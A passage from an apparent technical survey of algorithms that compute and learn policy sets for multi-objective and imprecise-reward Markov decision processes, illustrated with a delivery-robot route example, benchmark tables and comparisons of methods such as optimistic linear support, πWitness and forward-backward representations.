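Regan and Boutilier's algorithm computes a CCS, although they do not give it a separate name. It adds a policy only when it finds a reward for which the policies collected so far are not good enough, so it does not add one that only ties with them. The set sizes they report are therefore CCS sizes.

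### Dominance over a weight set

A planner that knows something about the weights can discard more policies than Pareto dominance allows. Say that V dominates V′ over the weight set W if w · (V − V′) ≥ 0 for every w in W. If W is a polytope, a linear program tests this:

minimize w · (V − V′) subject to w ∈ W

If the minimum is zero or more, V is at least as good as V′ whatever the true weights are, and the planner can discard V′. (If two policies dominate each other, they are equally good everywhere in W, and the planner keeps one of them.)

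A linear function over a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner, so comparing the two policies at the corners of W is enough. When all nonnegative weights that sum to one are allowed, each corner puts the whole weight on a single objective. V then passes the test exactly when it is at least as high as V′ in every component. This is Pareto dominance, except that equal vectors also pass.

If W shrinks, the minimum cannot fall, so existing dominance relations remain and new ones may appear. At first, no route dominates another over the robot's weight set. If the user then reveals that a parcel is worth at least as much as a unit of battery, w is between 1/2 and 1. At these two corners, A is worth 6 and 12, B is worth 6.5 and 8, C is worth 5 and 3, and D is worth 5 and 0. B is better than C and D at both corners, so only A and B remain. If the user narrows the range further by revealing that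 w is at least 0.6, A dominates every other route and the planner needs no more information.

The "or better" counts from the previous section are another case of the corner test. There the planner knows only the order of the rewards, which run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. At each corner of the feasible set, rewards at or above some level equal 1 and the rest equal 0, so a policy's value is its count of outcomes at that level or better. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* notes that comparing these counts gives the same result as the linear program until the user answers a question. Each answer adds a constraint to the program, which then finds dominances that the counts miss. Alizadeh and colleagues start with the easiest test, Pareto dominance, then try the linear program, and question the user only if both fail.

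A policy that no single alternative dominates can still be useless. Over the full range of w, neither B nor D dominates C, because C beats each of them somewhere. To find out whether a policy with value vector V is ever optimal, the planner has to compare it with all the others at the same w:

maximize δ subject to w ∈ W and w · (V − V′) ≥ δ for every other V′

A policy whose maximum is negative is never optimal. For C the maximum is −9/13. Regan and Boutilier call a policy "nondominated" if it passes this stricter test. For the robot, the pairwise test is enough to rule out C given a little information about w, since B dominates C once w is known to be at least 2/7, and D dominates C once w is known to be at most 1/2.

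A CCS computed for a large set of weights also covers every subset of those weights. A planner can therefore compute the CCS before interacting with the user, then discard policies as the range of possible weights narrows. Regan and Boutilier suggest this as a way to speed up preference elicitation.

### How large the set gets

An MDP with 64 states and two actions in each has 2⁶⁴ deterministic stationary policies, about 18 billion billion. Regan and Boutilier generated random MDPs to find out how many of these policies a planner needs. The states were combinations of binary attributes, and each action could lead to a few randomly chosen next states. The reward was a sum of terms for some of the attributes, and the planner knew only a random interval for each number in these terms. They averaged the results over 20 MDPs for each setting.

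In one series the reward depended on two attributes, and the number of states varied.

| States | Mean number of policies | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.06 s |
| 8 | 3.8 | 0.15 s |
| 16 | 7.2 | 0.43 s |
| 32 | 8.0 | 1.2 s |
| 64 | 11.3 | 4.9 s |

The planner needed only about three times as many policies for sixteen times as many states. The other series kept the number of states at 64 and varied the number of attributes in the reward. Each binary attribute adds two unknown numbers, one for each of its values, so the reward dimension is twice the number of attributes.

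| Reward dimension | Mean number of policies | Standard deviation | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 s |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 4.6 s |
| 6 | 760 | 707 | 20 min |
| 8 | 6,116 | 5,514 | 22.4 h |

The growth is even steeper than the dimensions suggest, because half of the unknown numbers are redundant. For each attribute, the discounted time a policy spends in states with it and the time it spends in states without it always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so only the difference between the rewards for presence and absence can affect which policy is best. The four rows therefore amount to one, two, three and four objectives whose weights can have either sign. With one such objective, two policies suffice, one that maximizes the time with the attribute and one that minimizes it. Going from two to three objectives multiplied the mean by about 74.

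The number of objectives limits how many policies can be optimal for some weights. If every state can be the starting state, the polytope of occupancy frequencies has a corner for every deterministic policy. Mapping occupancy frequencies to value vectors projects this polytope into a space with one dimension per objective. With few objectives, most corners land in the interior of the projection, so no weights make their policies optimal. If every state-action pair has its own objective, the projection loses nothing, and every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some weights. An MDP with seven states and five actions has 78,125 such policies. Regan and Boutilier gave every state-action pair its own reward interval and found more than 1,000 nondominated policies in some MDPs with only three to seven states.

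So a designer who can express the reward through two or three objectives can often compute the whole set, even with many states. With many objectives, it is better to approximate the set or learn about the weights first. The averages are only a rough guide because they come from one way of generating random MDPs and the standard deviations are almost as large as the means.

Alizadeh and colleagues computed approximate sets for random MDPs with 128 states and five actions. Their algorithm ignored any policy whose value vector was within a set tolerance of one it had already found. With a tolerance of 0.2, they found on average 8 vectors for two objectives, 43 for three and 4 for four. With a tolerance of 0.1, the averages were 8, 154 and 32. The drop from three objectives to four is probably due more to the tolerance than to the problems, because halving the tolerance made the four-objective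 sets eight times as large.

Many objectives can make the smallest CCS exponentially large. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* gives a simple construction. With nonnegative weights, the agent goes through ten stages, each with its own pair of objectives, and at each stage it gives one unit of reward to one objective in the pair. Each of the 1,024 combinations of choices is the only optimal one for some weights over the 20 objectives. But the problem is easy to solve once the weights are known, because the agent picks the objective with the higher weight at every stage. Storing the optimal policies in advance takes a lot of memory when the CCS is large, but a large CCS does not make planning hard after the weights are known.

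The set can be large even with two objectives. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025) covers finding the shortest route through a network when each road has two costs, such as time and money, and the traveler's trade-off between them is unknown. Carstensen proved that in some networks with n junctions, the number of routes needed to cover every trade-off is at least n to a power proportional to log n, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. Gusfield's upper bound of n^(log n + O(1)) is not much larger. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan later extended the lower bound to planar networks, in which no roads cross, refuting an earlier conjecture.

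These results carry over to MDPs. In Carstensen's networks, each road leads from one layer to the next. Dividing the costs in layer i by γⁱ cancels the discounting, so every route keeps its original total costs. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) proves the same bound for an agent maximizing its chances of reaching each of two targets. At every step of the construction, the agent has a small chance of ending up in each target. These chances are lower on roads with higher costs, so minimizing the two costs maximizes the two probabilities.

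No algorithm can list such a set in polynomial time, because the list is too long. Etessami and colleagues show that a planner can still compute, in polynomial time, a set that comes within a factor of 1 + ε of every achievable combination of probabilities. In Regan and Boutilier's random MDPs with 256 states and reward dimension 6, the first 500 policies were enough to compute minimax regret with an average error below 2%.

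## Computing the set when the model is known

Given the transition probabilities and the vector rewards, standard methods can solve the MDP for any single weight vector. But there are infinitely many weight vectors, so an algorithm must choose which ones to solve for and detect when its set is complete. Convex hull value iteration avoids the choice by planning for all weights at once. Optimistic linear support solves for a short sequence of carefully chosen weights. πWitness looks for small changes to known policies that would be improvements under some weights.

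All three resemble algorithms for POMDPs, where a plan's value is linear in the agent's probabilities for the hidden states (its "belief"), just as w · V is linear in the weights. Researchers on both MOMDPs and IRMDPs could therefore adapt methods for finding every plan that is optimal for some belief to find every policy that is optimal for some weights. Their problem is easier because the weights are fixed, so a finite set of stationary policies is enough. In a POMDP, each observation changes the belief, so a plan must cover every sequence of observations, and no algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon POMDP exactly.

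### Convex hull value iteration

Ordinary value iteration keeps one number for each state, an estimate of the best value obtainable from there. To update it, the planner adds each action's immediate reward to the discounted average of the next states' values, and keeps the largest result. Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration (2008) keeps a set of value vectors in each state instead. Painter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search*, give the update for a fixed number of steps. With discounting it becomes

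Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = prune(the union of Q(s, a) over all actions a)

Here Q(s, a) and V(s) are sets of vectors. Multiplying a set by a number multiplies every vector in it, and adding two sets gives every sum of a vector from one and a vector from the other. Each sum corresponds to a choice of what to do in each possible next state.

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to state x or state y with equal probability. From x the agent can get (4, 0) or (0, 4), and from y it can get (2, 0) or (0, 6). Ignoring the discount, the four combinations of choices have expected returns (3, 0), (2, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 5). The planner can discard (1, 2), which comes from pursuing the second objective in x and the first in y. The agent would pursue the second objective in x only if the first objective's weight w is at most 1/2, and the first objective in y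 only if w is at least 3/4, so no weight would lead it to do both.

Pruning keeps the sets from growing too quickly. If an action can lead to three states with ten vectors each, there are 1,000 possible sums. With two objectives, the best vector in each state changes at most nine times as w goes from 0 to 1, so the best sum changes at most 27 times and the planner needs at most 28 sums. It can add the sets one at a time and prune after each addition, so it never has to store all 1,000.

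Painter and colleagues describe pruning as removing Pareto-dominated vectors. This is safe, but it would keep a vector like the robot's route C. The linear program from the previous section also removes C, because it compares a vector with all the others at the same w.

For any fixed w, the highest w · V in each state changes as it would in ordinary value iteration with the reward w · r. Each sweep through the states therefore shrinks the error by at least a factor of γ for every w. The planner stops when another sweep would change the highest value by less than a set tolerance at every w. The result is a coverage set for every possible starting state, accurate to within a known error. This is more than necessary if the process always starts in the same state and visits few states.

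For large problems, Painter and colleagues build a search tree by simulating what could happen from the starting state, and keep a set of vectors at each node. They show why one average vector per action is not enough. Suppose one action earns (0, 4), another earns (4, 0), and a third leads to a choice between (6, 0) and (0, 6). If simulations of the third action split evenly between the two outcomes, its average is (3, 3). A planner using these averages would choose the first action for a user who cares only about the second objective, earning 4 instead of 6. In tests on a treasure-hunting problem, their tree search scaled better than convex hull value iteration for the same amount of computation.

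### Optimistic linear support

Optimistic linear support, a method by Roijers and colleagues, uses an ordinary MDP solver as a subroutine. It first solves for the weight vectors that put all the weight on one objective. After that it solves only at corner weights, where the best policy found so far changes. For the robot, it calls the solver five times.

| Call | w | Best value known before | Upper bound | Best route | Gain |
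|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | none | D | |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | none | A | 12 |
| 3 | 5/11 | 5.45 | 10.91 | B | 0.91 |
| 4 | 5/13 | 6.15 | 6.92 | B and D | 0 |
| 5 | 5/9 | 6.67 | 7.41 | A and B | 0 |

The first two solver calls return routes D and A, which are worth 10 − 10w and 12w. These lines cross at w = 5/11, where both routes are worth 60/11. At that weight, the solver finds route B, which is worth 70/11, a gain of 10/11. B's line crosses D's at w = 5/13 and A's at w = 5/9, so these are the new corners. Neither yields an improvement, so the algorithm stops with A, B and D.

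Checking the corners is enough because the optimal value V\* is convex. The best known value is a straight line between two neighbouring corners. V\* minus this line is also convex, so it is largest at one of the ends. If no policy improves on the known ones at any corner, no policy improves on them anywhere.

Convexity also provides the upper bounds. V\*(0) = 10 and V\*(1) = 12, so V\*(5/11) cannot lie above the line joining these two points, which is at 10.91 there. With more objectives, a small linear program computes the bound. The algorithm always solves next at the corner with the largest possible gain, which is why it is called "optimistic". After the third call, the possible gains are 0.77 at 5/13 and 0.74 at 5/9, so a planner willing to lose up to 0.8 can stop there.

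With two objectives, finding n policies (n ≥ 2) takes at most 2n − 1 calls, one for each policy and one for each corner between neighbours. With more objectives, the regions of weights have more corners, and checking all of them can take far more calls than there are policies.

### πWitness

Regan and Boutilier based πWitness on the Witness algorithm for POMDPs. πWitness takes an MDP with a polytope of feasible rewards and returns a CCS for those rewards. It relies on the standard fact that if a policy is not optimal for some reward, then changing its action in a single state, for the first step only, can improve the policy for that reward.

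If the set found so far is incomplete, then none of the known policies is optimal for some feasible reward. Some one-step change improves the best known policy for that reward, and the changed policy is then better than every known policy for that reward. The planner can therefore detect any gap in its set by checking one-step changes to the policies it already has.

The algorithm proceeds as follows.

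1. Pick any feasible reward, find an optimal policy for it, and put that policy in the set and on a list of policies to examine.
2. Take a policy from the list. For each state s and action a, consider taking a if the process starts in s and following the policy otherwise.
3. Use a linear program to look for a reward for which this changed policy is better than every policy in the set. Such a reward is a "witness".
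4. If there is a witness, solve the MDP for it, add the optimal policy to the set and the list, and repeat step 3 for the same change.
5. Stop when the list is empty.

If the rewards are weighted sums of known objectives, the linear program can search for weights directly:

maximize δ subject to w ∈ W and w · (V^(s:a) − V′) ≥ δ for every known V′

where V^(s:a) is the value vector of the changed policy. A positive maximum means that the planner has found a witness. The program has one variable for each objective plus δ, whereas a search over rewards has one for each state-action pair plus δ.

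Suppose the planner starts the robot example at w = 1/2 and finds B. It first considers changing B to A, which helps most at w = 1, and solving there gives A. It then considers changing B to C. At w = 0, C is worth 7, B is worth 5, and A is worth 0, so w = 0 is a witness. Solving there gives D, which is worth 10, so the planner adds D to the set, and C never enters it. No other change has a witness. In total, the algorithm solves the MDP three times and runs eleven linear programs.

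The published algorithm's formula for the effect of a one-step change needs correcting. The change should alter the policy's value by p₀(s)(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) is the policy's value from s and Q(s, a) is its value from s if it takes action a first. In *A Geometric Approach to Find Nondominated Policies to Imprecise Reward MDPs*, da Silva and Costa point out that the original formula implicitly uses a different distribution over starting states, in effect comparing Q(s, a) with the policy's average value over all starting states. In an unusually good state, an action could then look like an improvement when it is not.

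πWitness solves one MDP for each policy it finds. For each policy it also runs about |S||A| linear programs, whose size depends on the MDP, the number of constraints on the reward and the number of policies found. The running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the input and the output together. The planner thus avoids searching through all the deterministic policies when only a few matter. The work can still be considerable. With 64 states, 5 actions and 760 policies, there are about 243,000 linear programs, many with hundreds of constraints.

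Regan and Boutilier also used πWitness to build partial sets. They examined policies in order of the gain each had brought when added to the set, largest first. In informal tests, this reduced the error much faster than examining policies in order of discovery. In the 256-state MDPs mentioned earlier, finding the first 500 policies took under two hours on average. But stopping early gives no bound on how much the set may be missing.

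### Error bounds and convex hulls

Regan and Boutilier solved this problem a year later with the nondominated region vertex algorithm. Like optimistic linear support, it adapts Cheng's linear support method for POMDPs. It divides the feasible rewards into regions according to which known policy is best, solves the MDP at every corner of these regions, and adds the policy with the largest gain. This gain is also the exact error of the current set, by the convexity argument above, and the algorithm stops when it falls below a threshold.

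They compared it with πWitness on random MDPs with 128 states and reward dimensions of 6 and 8. The new algorithm was faster, but its lead was smaller in the higher dimension, probably because it has to list all the corners, whose number rises steeply with the dimension, while πWitness never lists them. The error fell to well under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000.

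In the same year, da Silva and Costa derived a similar method, πHull, from geometry. The value vectors of all policies span a polytope, and πHull builds it up from the inside. It starts with the convex hull of a few value vectors. For each face of the hull, it solves the MDP with weights perpendicular to the face. If the optimal policy's value vector lies beyond the face, it becomes a new corner of the hull. Otherwise the face belongs to the final polytope. For the robot, the line from A to D is perpendicular to the weights (5/11, 6/11), and solving the MDP with these weights gives B. The policies on a face all tie at the weights perpendicular to it, so a face corresponds to a corner weight in optimistic linear support. If the weights perpendicular to a face are not feasible, πHull uses linear programs to look for feasible ones.

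Da Silva and Costa estimate that each new vector adds around 32 faces with five features (their term for objectives) and about a million with ten. They therefore let πHull process only a limited number of faces before adding each policy. In random MDPs with 50 states, this version took at most a quarter as long per policy as a modified πWitness, and its policies were about equally good for computing minimax regret. It also works with any MDP solver, including approximate ones, because it needs only the value vectors and does not iterate over states and actions. Da Silva and Costa do not prove that it finds every policy that is optimal for some feasible weights.

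### Moving from one policy to its neighbours

Oh and Kim noticed that πWitness slows down as its set grows because every linear program compares a change with all the known policies. Their geometric traversal algorithm avoids these comparisons. A policy is optimal for a reward exactly when no one-step change improves it, so the planner can describe the region of rewards where a policy is optimal with at most |S||A| linear inequalities, using that policy alone. To cross each boundary of the region, the planner looks for a reward that violates one inequality and satisfies the rest. It then solves the MDP for that reward and continues from any new policy it finds.

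For the robot's route B, the inequalities are w ≤ 5/9 (against A), w ≥ 2/7 (against C) and w ≥ 5/13 (against D). The best route changes from B to A when w rises above 5/9, and from B to D when w falls below 5/13. The inequality against C is redundant, because any w that is at least 5/13 is also at least 2/7.

The work per policy does not depend on how many policies the planner already has, so the total time grows linearly with the number of policies. The linear program accepts any reward at least a small distance beyond the boundary, so it could skip a very thin region. In Oh and Kim's tests on random MDPs, the algorithm was usually orders of magnitude faster than πWitness.

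They also tested an approximate version, which follows random straight lines through the feasible rewards and collects the policies whose regions the lines cross. The table shows how long this version and the early-stopping version of πWitness took to bring the error in minimax regret below 5%, and how many policies each had found by then.

| States | Reward dimension | Full set | Traversal | πWitness |
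|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 31 | 0.3 s, 13 policies | 2.5 s, 14 policies |
| 32 | 3 | 716 | 3.3 s, 155 policies | 109 s, 71 policies |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252 | 22 s, 442 policies | 357 s, 50 policies |
| 64 | 4 | 10,697 | 26 s, 730 policies | 243 s, 72 policies |

Using the random lines is much faster but collects up to ten times as many policies, because the lines aren't chosen to find the most useful ones. A longer computation may be worthwhile if it produces a smaller set that will be used many times.

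In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) use neighbouring policies to describe the whole Pareto front when each objective is a long-run average cost per step. They assume that under every stationary policy the process has a single group of states that it keeps returning to, so the averages do not depend on where it starts. The share of time a policy spends on each state and action then replaces the discounted occupancy frequencies. The possible shares again form a polytope with deterministic policies at its corners, and the policies at neighbouring corners differ in their action for just one state.

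A planner can therefore reach every point on the edge between two such policies by randomizing in that one state. To give the first policy's costs a share b and the second's a share 1 − b, it should choose the first policy's action with probability

α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂)

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the shares of time that the two policies spend in that state. If these are 1/2 and 1/5, an equal mixture requires α = 5/7. The first policy returns to the state sooner, so the planner has to choose it more often to give it half the time.

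Each deterministic policy has at most |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, which is 256 for 64 states and 5 actions, so a search along the front has few candidates at each step. But the search has to check that the edge to a neighbour lies on the front. Luo and Pappas state that the edge does whenever both policies are Pareto optimal, but the robot is a counterexample. If the robot chooses a route every day, the problem has one state, so all the routes are neighbours. A and D are both Pareto optimal, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives on average 6 parcels and 5 units of battery, while B gives 8 and 5, so the edge between A and D is not on the front.

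Luo and Pappas work out one case in full but do not give a general search procedure. In that case, a sensor monitors a changing system and decides at each step whether to send an update. The objectives are a low estimation error and few transmissions. Earlier work had shown that for any penalty per transmission, the best policy is to transmit once a certain number of steps have passed since the last successful update. Neighbouring policies on the front therefore have consecutive thresholds, and the planner can trace the front by evaluating them in order, without solving any MDP. In one example, the same policy is optimal for every penalty between 108.7 and 178.1, so trying more than one penalty in that range would be redundant.

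### Approximating the set

Trying evenly spaced weights is simple but can miss useful policies. With w = 0, 1/2 and 1, the planner finds the robot's routes D, B and A. With w = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, it finds only D and A, and loses 10/11 at w = 5/11. Using one more weight makes the result worse, and the planner cannot tell from the result that B is missing.

In *Regret-Based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multiobjective Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Wilde and colleagues (2024) choose a limited number of weights to reduce the largest possible regret. With n objectives, their algorithm starts with the n weight vectors that each put all the weight on one objective, and treats everything between them as one region. In each region, a linear program finds the weights with the largest gap between the best solution from the region's corners and a bound on the optimum. The algorithm solves the problem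 at the weights with the largest gap overall, splits the region containing them into at most n smaller ones, and repeats. It stops after a set number of solves or when the largest gap is small enough.

With two objectives, this method chooses the same weights as optimistic linear support. With more, it computes each bound from only the n solutions at the corners of a region, which makes the bounds looser but keeps the linear programs small. The extra work per solve grows only as n³.

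Botros and colleagues state that if there are finitely many solutions, the algorithm needs only as many weights as V\* has linear pieces, but it can need more. Suppose the robot has another route with 10 parcels and 3 units of battery, which is optimal for w between 1/2 and 3/5. V\* then has four pieces. The fourth solve is at 5/13, where the possible gain is slightly larger than at 5/9, and it finds nothing new. The fifth, at 5/9, finds the missing route. If the algorithm stopped after four solves, the loss would be known to be at most 0.74.

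They tested the method on planning paths for a vehicle with a limited turning circle, where the objectives were length and discomfort. In one example with seven weights, the method's largest regret was about a tenth of the largest regret with evenly spaced weights, which produced many nearly identical paths. Over randomized goals, three well-chosen weights did about as well as ten evenly spaced ones. These planning problems were not MDPs, but the argument requires only bounded objectives and an exact solver for weighted sums.

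The algorithm relies on an exact solver. In a routing problem with 20 robots and an approximate solver, it stopped making progress after three iterations, and evenly spaced weights eventually did better. Botros and colleagues fixed this by storing every solution found and using the best stored one at each weight, which restores the shape that the bounds depend on. The same precaution makes sense for optimistic linear support when an MDP is too large to solve exactly.

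Alizadeh and colleagues approximate the set by changing many actions at once. Their algorithm starts with a policy that is optimal for each component of the reward. For each policy, it computes an advantage vector for every action in every state, which gives the effect of a one-step change on each component. It groups advantages that point in similar directions and makes all the changes in a group together. It keeps a new vector only if it lies outside the current convex hull and differs from the known vectors by more than a tolerance. The stored vector is an estimate of the new policy's value, because adding up the advantages gives the exact value of making the changes on the first step only.

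They compared this with interactive value iteration, which plans separately for each user and asks questions along the way. With two objectives and a tolerance of 0.1, computing the set took 58 seconds, after which finding a policy took about 1 second per user instead of 10. Computing the set therefore saves time overall once there are seven users. With three objectives, computing the set took 52 minutes, and finding a policy then took 229 seconds per user instead of 7, so it never saves time. But it reduced the number of questions from 42 to 16 with about the same loss, which may matter more if the user's time is valuable.

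### Using the methods in the other field

Most of these algorithms would work in either field. The region vertex algorithm and optimistic linear support differ mainly in how they choose the next policy. The first solves the MDP at every new corner to find the actual gains, while the second uses upper bounds to decide which corners to solve first. Those bounds could save the IRMDP algorithm some calls to the solver. If the weights are partly known, optimistic linear support can start from the corners of the weight set, as the IRMDP algorithm does with feasible rewards, and convex hull value iteration can prune vectors that are optimal only outside that set. πWitness and geometric traversal need only a list of objectives to search over weights instead of rewards.

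The experiments do not show which method is best. Regan and Boutilier, Oh and Kim, and da Silva and Costa all used πWitness as the baseline for their later algorithms. Painter and colleagues compared their tree search with convex hull value iteration, and Botros and colleagues compared their method with evenly spaced weights and another adaptive method. None of them compared optimistic linear support or convex hull value iteration with an IRMDP algorithm on the same problems. The amount of computation each method needs suggests that solving at corners should work well with two or three objectives, when there are few corners to check. With more objectives, πWitness and geometric traversal have an advantage because their computation per policy does not depend on the number of corners.

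## Learning policies for all weights when the dynamics are unknown

The algorithms of the previous section need the transition probabilities. A learner without them has to try actions and record what happens, as in reinforcement learning. Each record, called a transition, consists of a state, an action, the reward for each objective and the next state. The user specifies the weights only after training, so the learner has to prepare for every weight vector. A single transition can improve its behaviour for all of them, because the weights do not affect where an action leads.

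### Policies that take the weights as input

A common solution is to train one neural network that takes the state and the weights w as inputs and outputs a probability for each action. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) applies this to a humanoid robot, whose behaviour changes with w while the network's parameters stay the same. Training a separate policy for each w is less efficient because, as *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* points out, the learner may have to learn similar behaviour twice.

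Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train such a policy as follows.

1. Draw a random w and let the policy act on it until the episode ends, then draw another.
2. Store each state, action and reward vector together with the w in use.
3. Use a second network, the critic, to predict the return for each objective. Compute each action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out for that objective than the critic predicted.
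4. Update the policy so that actions with a high weighted advantage become more likely, and update the critic to match the observed returns.

The critic predicts unweighted returns but still needs w as an input, because the policy depends on w. At run time the user supplies w, and the policy network picks actions without further learning or planning.

Ambadkar and colleagues build on proximal policy optimization, which clips the training signal so that one batch of data cannot change the policy too much. Many earlier methods combine the objectives' advantages into one weighted number before clipping. Their method clips each objective's signal separately and applies the weights afterwards. They argue that early weighting makes conflicting advantages cancel, and in their experiments early weighting removed 60–65% of the total advantage.

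Some of this cancellation is correct. If an action gains four parcels and uses four units of battery, a user with equal weights is indifferent, and the policy should not change. Without clipping or rescaling, the order of the steps would make no difference because the update is linear in the weights, so the benefit must come from clipping and from rescaling each objective's advantages. Rescaling, which divides each objective's advantages by their standard deviation σᵢ, also makes the update follow weights proportional to wᵢ/σᵢ instead of wᵢ.

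They also add a penalty that makes the policy's behaviour differ between nearby weights in proportion to the distance between them. This doesn't quite fit weighted sums, because the delivery robot should take route B for every w from 5/13 to 5/9, and the penalty would push it to vary its behaviour within that range. But the penalty helped in practice. Without it, the policy for a simulated humanoid collapsed to a single trade-off.

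Their method had the highest average utility over random weights on all six continuous-control tasks when every method was trained for the same number of steps. With two objectives, it scored 398 on a simulated four-legged "ant", compared with 216 for the best alternative, and 556 on the humanoid, compared with 367. Its lead was small on a building-control task with nine objectives, where it scored 3,500 compared with 3,440.

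A weighted sum also makes the network's task harder because the best policy changes abruptly at certain weights, as from D to B at w = 5/13. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* replaces the weighted sum with a smooth nonlinear utility, under which the best value vector changes continuously. The paper compares six methods on eight tasks with discrete actions. On hypervolume, the volume of objective values that the learned policies can match or beat, this method had an average rank of 1.75, and a version with weighted sums had 4.25. On average utility, the ranks were closer, at 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping confidence intervals. The continuity proof covers finite MDPs but not neural networks.

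### Successor features

Another approach is to store a few policies with enough information to re-evaluate them for any weights. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of some features φ of the states and actions it will encounter:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

If the features are the rewards for the objectives, ψ^π(s, a) is the value vector for taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The value under weights w is then w · ψ^π(s, a), so the learner can evaluate π for a new w without running the policy again.

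The learner can also combine stored policies into a new one. In the earlier example with two equally likely states, the learner could get (4, 0) or (0, 4) from x, and (2, 0) or (0, 6) from y. Suppose it has stored one policy that always pursues the first objective and one that always pursues the second. With a weight of 0.6 on the first objective, these policies are worth 1.8 and 2.0. By comparing inner products in each state, the learner chooses the first objective in x (2.4 against 1.6) and the second in y (2.4 against 1.2). This combination is worth 2.4.

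This rule, generalized policy improvement, never does worse than the best stored policy. It can miss the optimal policy because it values each action as if one of the stored policies were followed afterwards. The learner therefore still has to choose which policies to store. Alegre and colleagues use optimistic linear support to choose the weights for training them.

*Successor Feature Sets* (2021) covers all policies instead of a fixed list. It represents them as a convex set of matrices, one for each policy, which a planner can use to find the optimal value for a new reward. The algorithm that computes this set generalizes value iteration for POMDPs, so it resembles convex hull value iteration.

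Successor features can also depend on the task. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes a network ψ(s, a, z), where the vector z represents the task, and a policy that picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z. If the features are the objectives and z is the weight vector, the policy is weight-conditioned.

### Preparing for any reward function

Successor features cover only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. In reward-free reinforcement learning, the learner explores without seeing any rewards and must then produce a good policy for whatever reward function it receives, without exploring further. This setting is like an IRMDP in which every reward function is feasible and the transition probabilities are also unknown.

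Chen, Hung and colleagues argue in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that learning for unknown weights is a special case of learning for every scalar reward. Each w gives a scalar reward w · r(s, a), so a learner with an optimal policy for every scalar reward has one for every w. This is true of the policies the learner must produce, but a multi-objective learner also sees the reward vectors during training, so it can concentrate on a small family of reward functions.

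They adapt the forward-backward method of Touati and Ollivier, which approximates occupancy frequencies. Let M^π(s, a, s′, a′) be the occupancy frequency of action a′ in state s′ when policy π starts with action a in state s. For any reward R,

Q^π(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a, s′, a′) R(s′, a′)

where the sum is over all s′ and a′. With 500 state-action pairs, M has 250,000 entries for each policy. The forward-backward method approximates each entry by an inner product of two vectors, which are the outputs of neural networks F and B:

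M(s, a, s′, a′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′)

The latent vector z identifies the policy. Substituting this into the sum gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_R, where z_R = Σ B(s′, a′) R(s′, a′)

The policy for z always picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Given a reward R, the learner computes z_R and follows the policy for z_R, which is optimal if the approximation is exact. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that, unlike successor features, this method needs no separate objective for learning the features.

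According to *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026), the method may fail to find an optimal policy that chooses its actions uniformly at random. This limitation is harmless here because, with a weighted sum of rewards, some deterministic policy is always optimal too.

In practice, the learner computes z_R by averaging B(s, a)R(s, a) over stored transitions. For a weighted sum this gives

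z_w = Hw

where H is the average of B(s, a) r(s, a)ᵀ and has one column for each objective. The value is then F(s, a, z) · Hw = (HᵀF(s, a, z)) · w, so HᵀF(s, a, z) gives the policy's successor features for the objectives.

### Training on relevant rewards

The original method trains on latent vectors drawn from a normal distribution. With three objectives and 300 latent dimensions, the vectors z_w span at most three dimensions, so random draws are almost never close to them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the original method therefore trains on reward functions and parts of the environment that do not matter for the objectives.

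Training only on the vectors z_w would be too narrow, because F and B are inaccurate early in training and the learner could settle on a poor set of latent vectors. The paper's preference-guided exploration is a compromise between training only on these vectors and drawing latent vectors at random. The learner draws a random w and a batch of stored transitions, averages B(s, a)(w · r) over the batch, and rescales the result to a fixed length. In effect, it trains on a reward that counts only the transitions in the batch. Different batches give different latent vectors for the same w, and most of these are closer to the relevant ones than random draws would be.

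The learner trains F and B so that the expected future visits from one state equal the visit at the next step plus γ times the expected visits after that. Chen and colleagues also add a loss that compares F(s, a, z) · z with the observed weighted reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The original method can use a similar loss, but it must compute a reward from z because it has no observed rewards.

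The experiments used six simulated robots, with three million training steps and five random seeds per task. The robots had to move fast and save energy, and some had other objectives, such as jumping high or swinging their elbows. The baselines were the original forward-backward method and various multi-objective methods, some of which train a single policy and some several. The table shows average utility over random weights.

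| Task | Objectives | Modified method | Original method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2 | 7,690 | 1,260 | 6,850 (Q-Pensieve) |
| Walker | 2 | 1,870 | 290 | 1,920 (GPI-LS) |
| Hopper | 3 | 2,360 | 10 | 1,820 (Q-Pensieve) |
| Ant | 3 | 3,430 | 10 | 1,810 (Q-Pensieve) |
| Humanoid | 2 | 813 | 244 | 451 (Q-Pensieve) |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1,110 | 550 | 720 (GPI-LS) |

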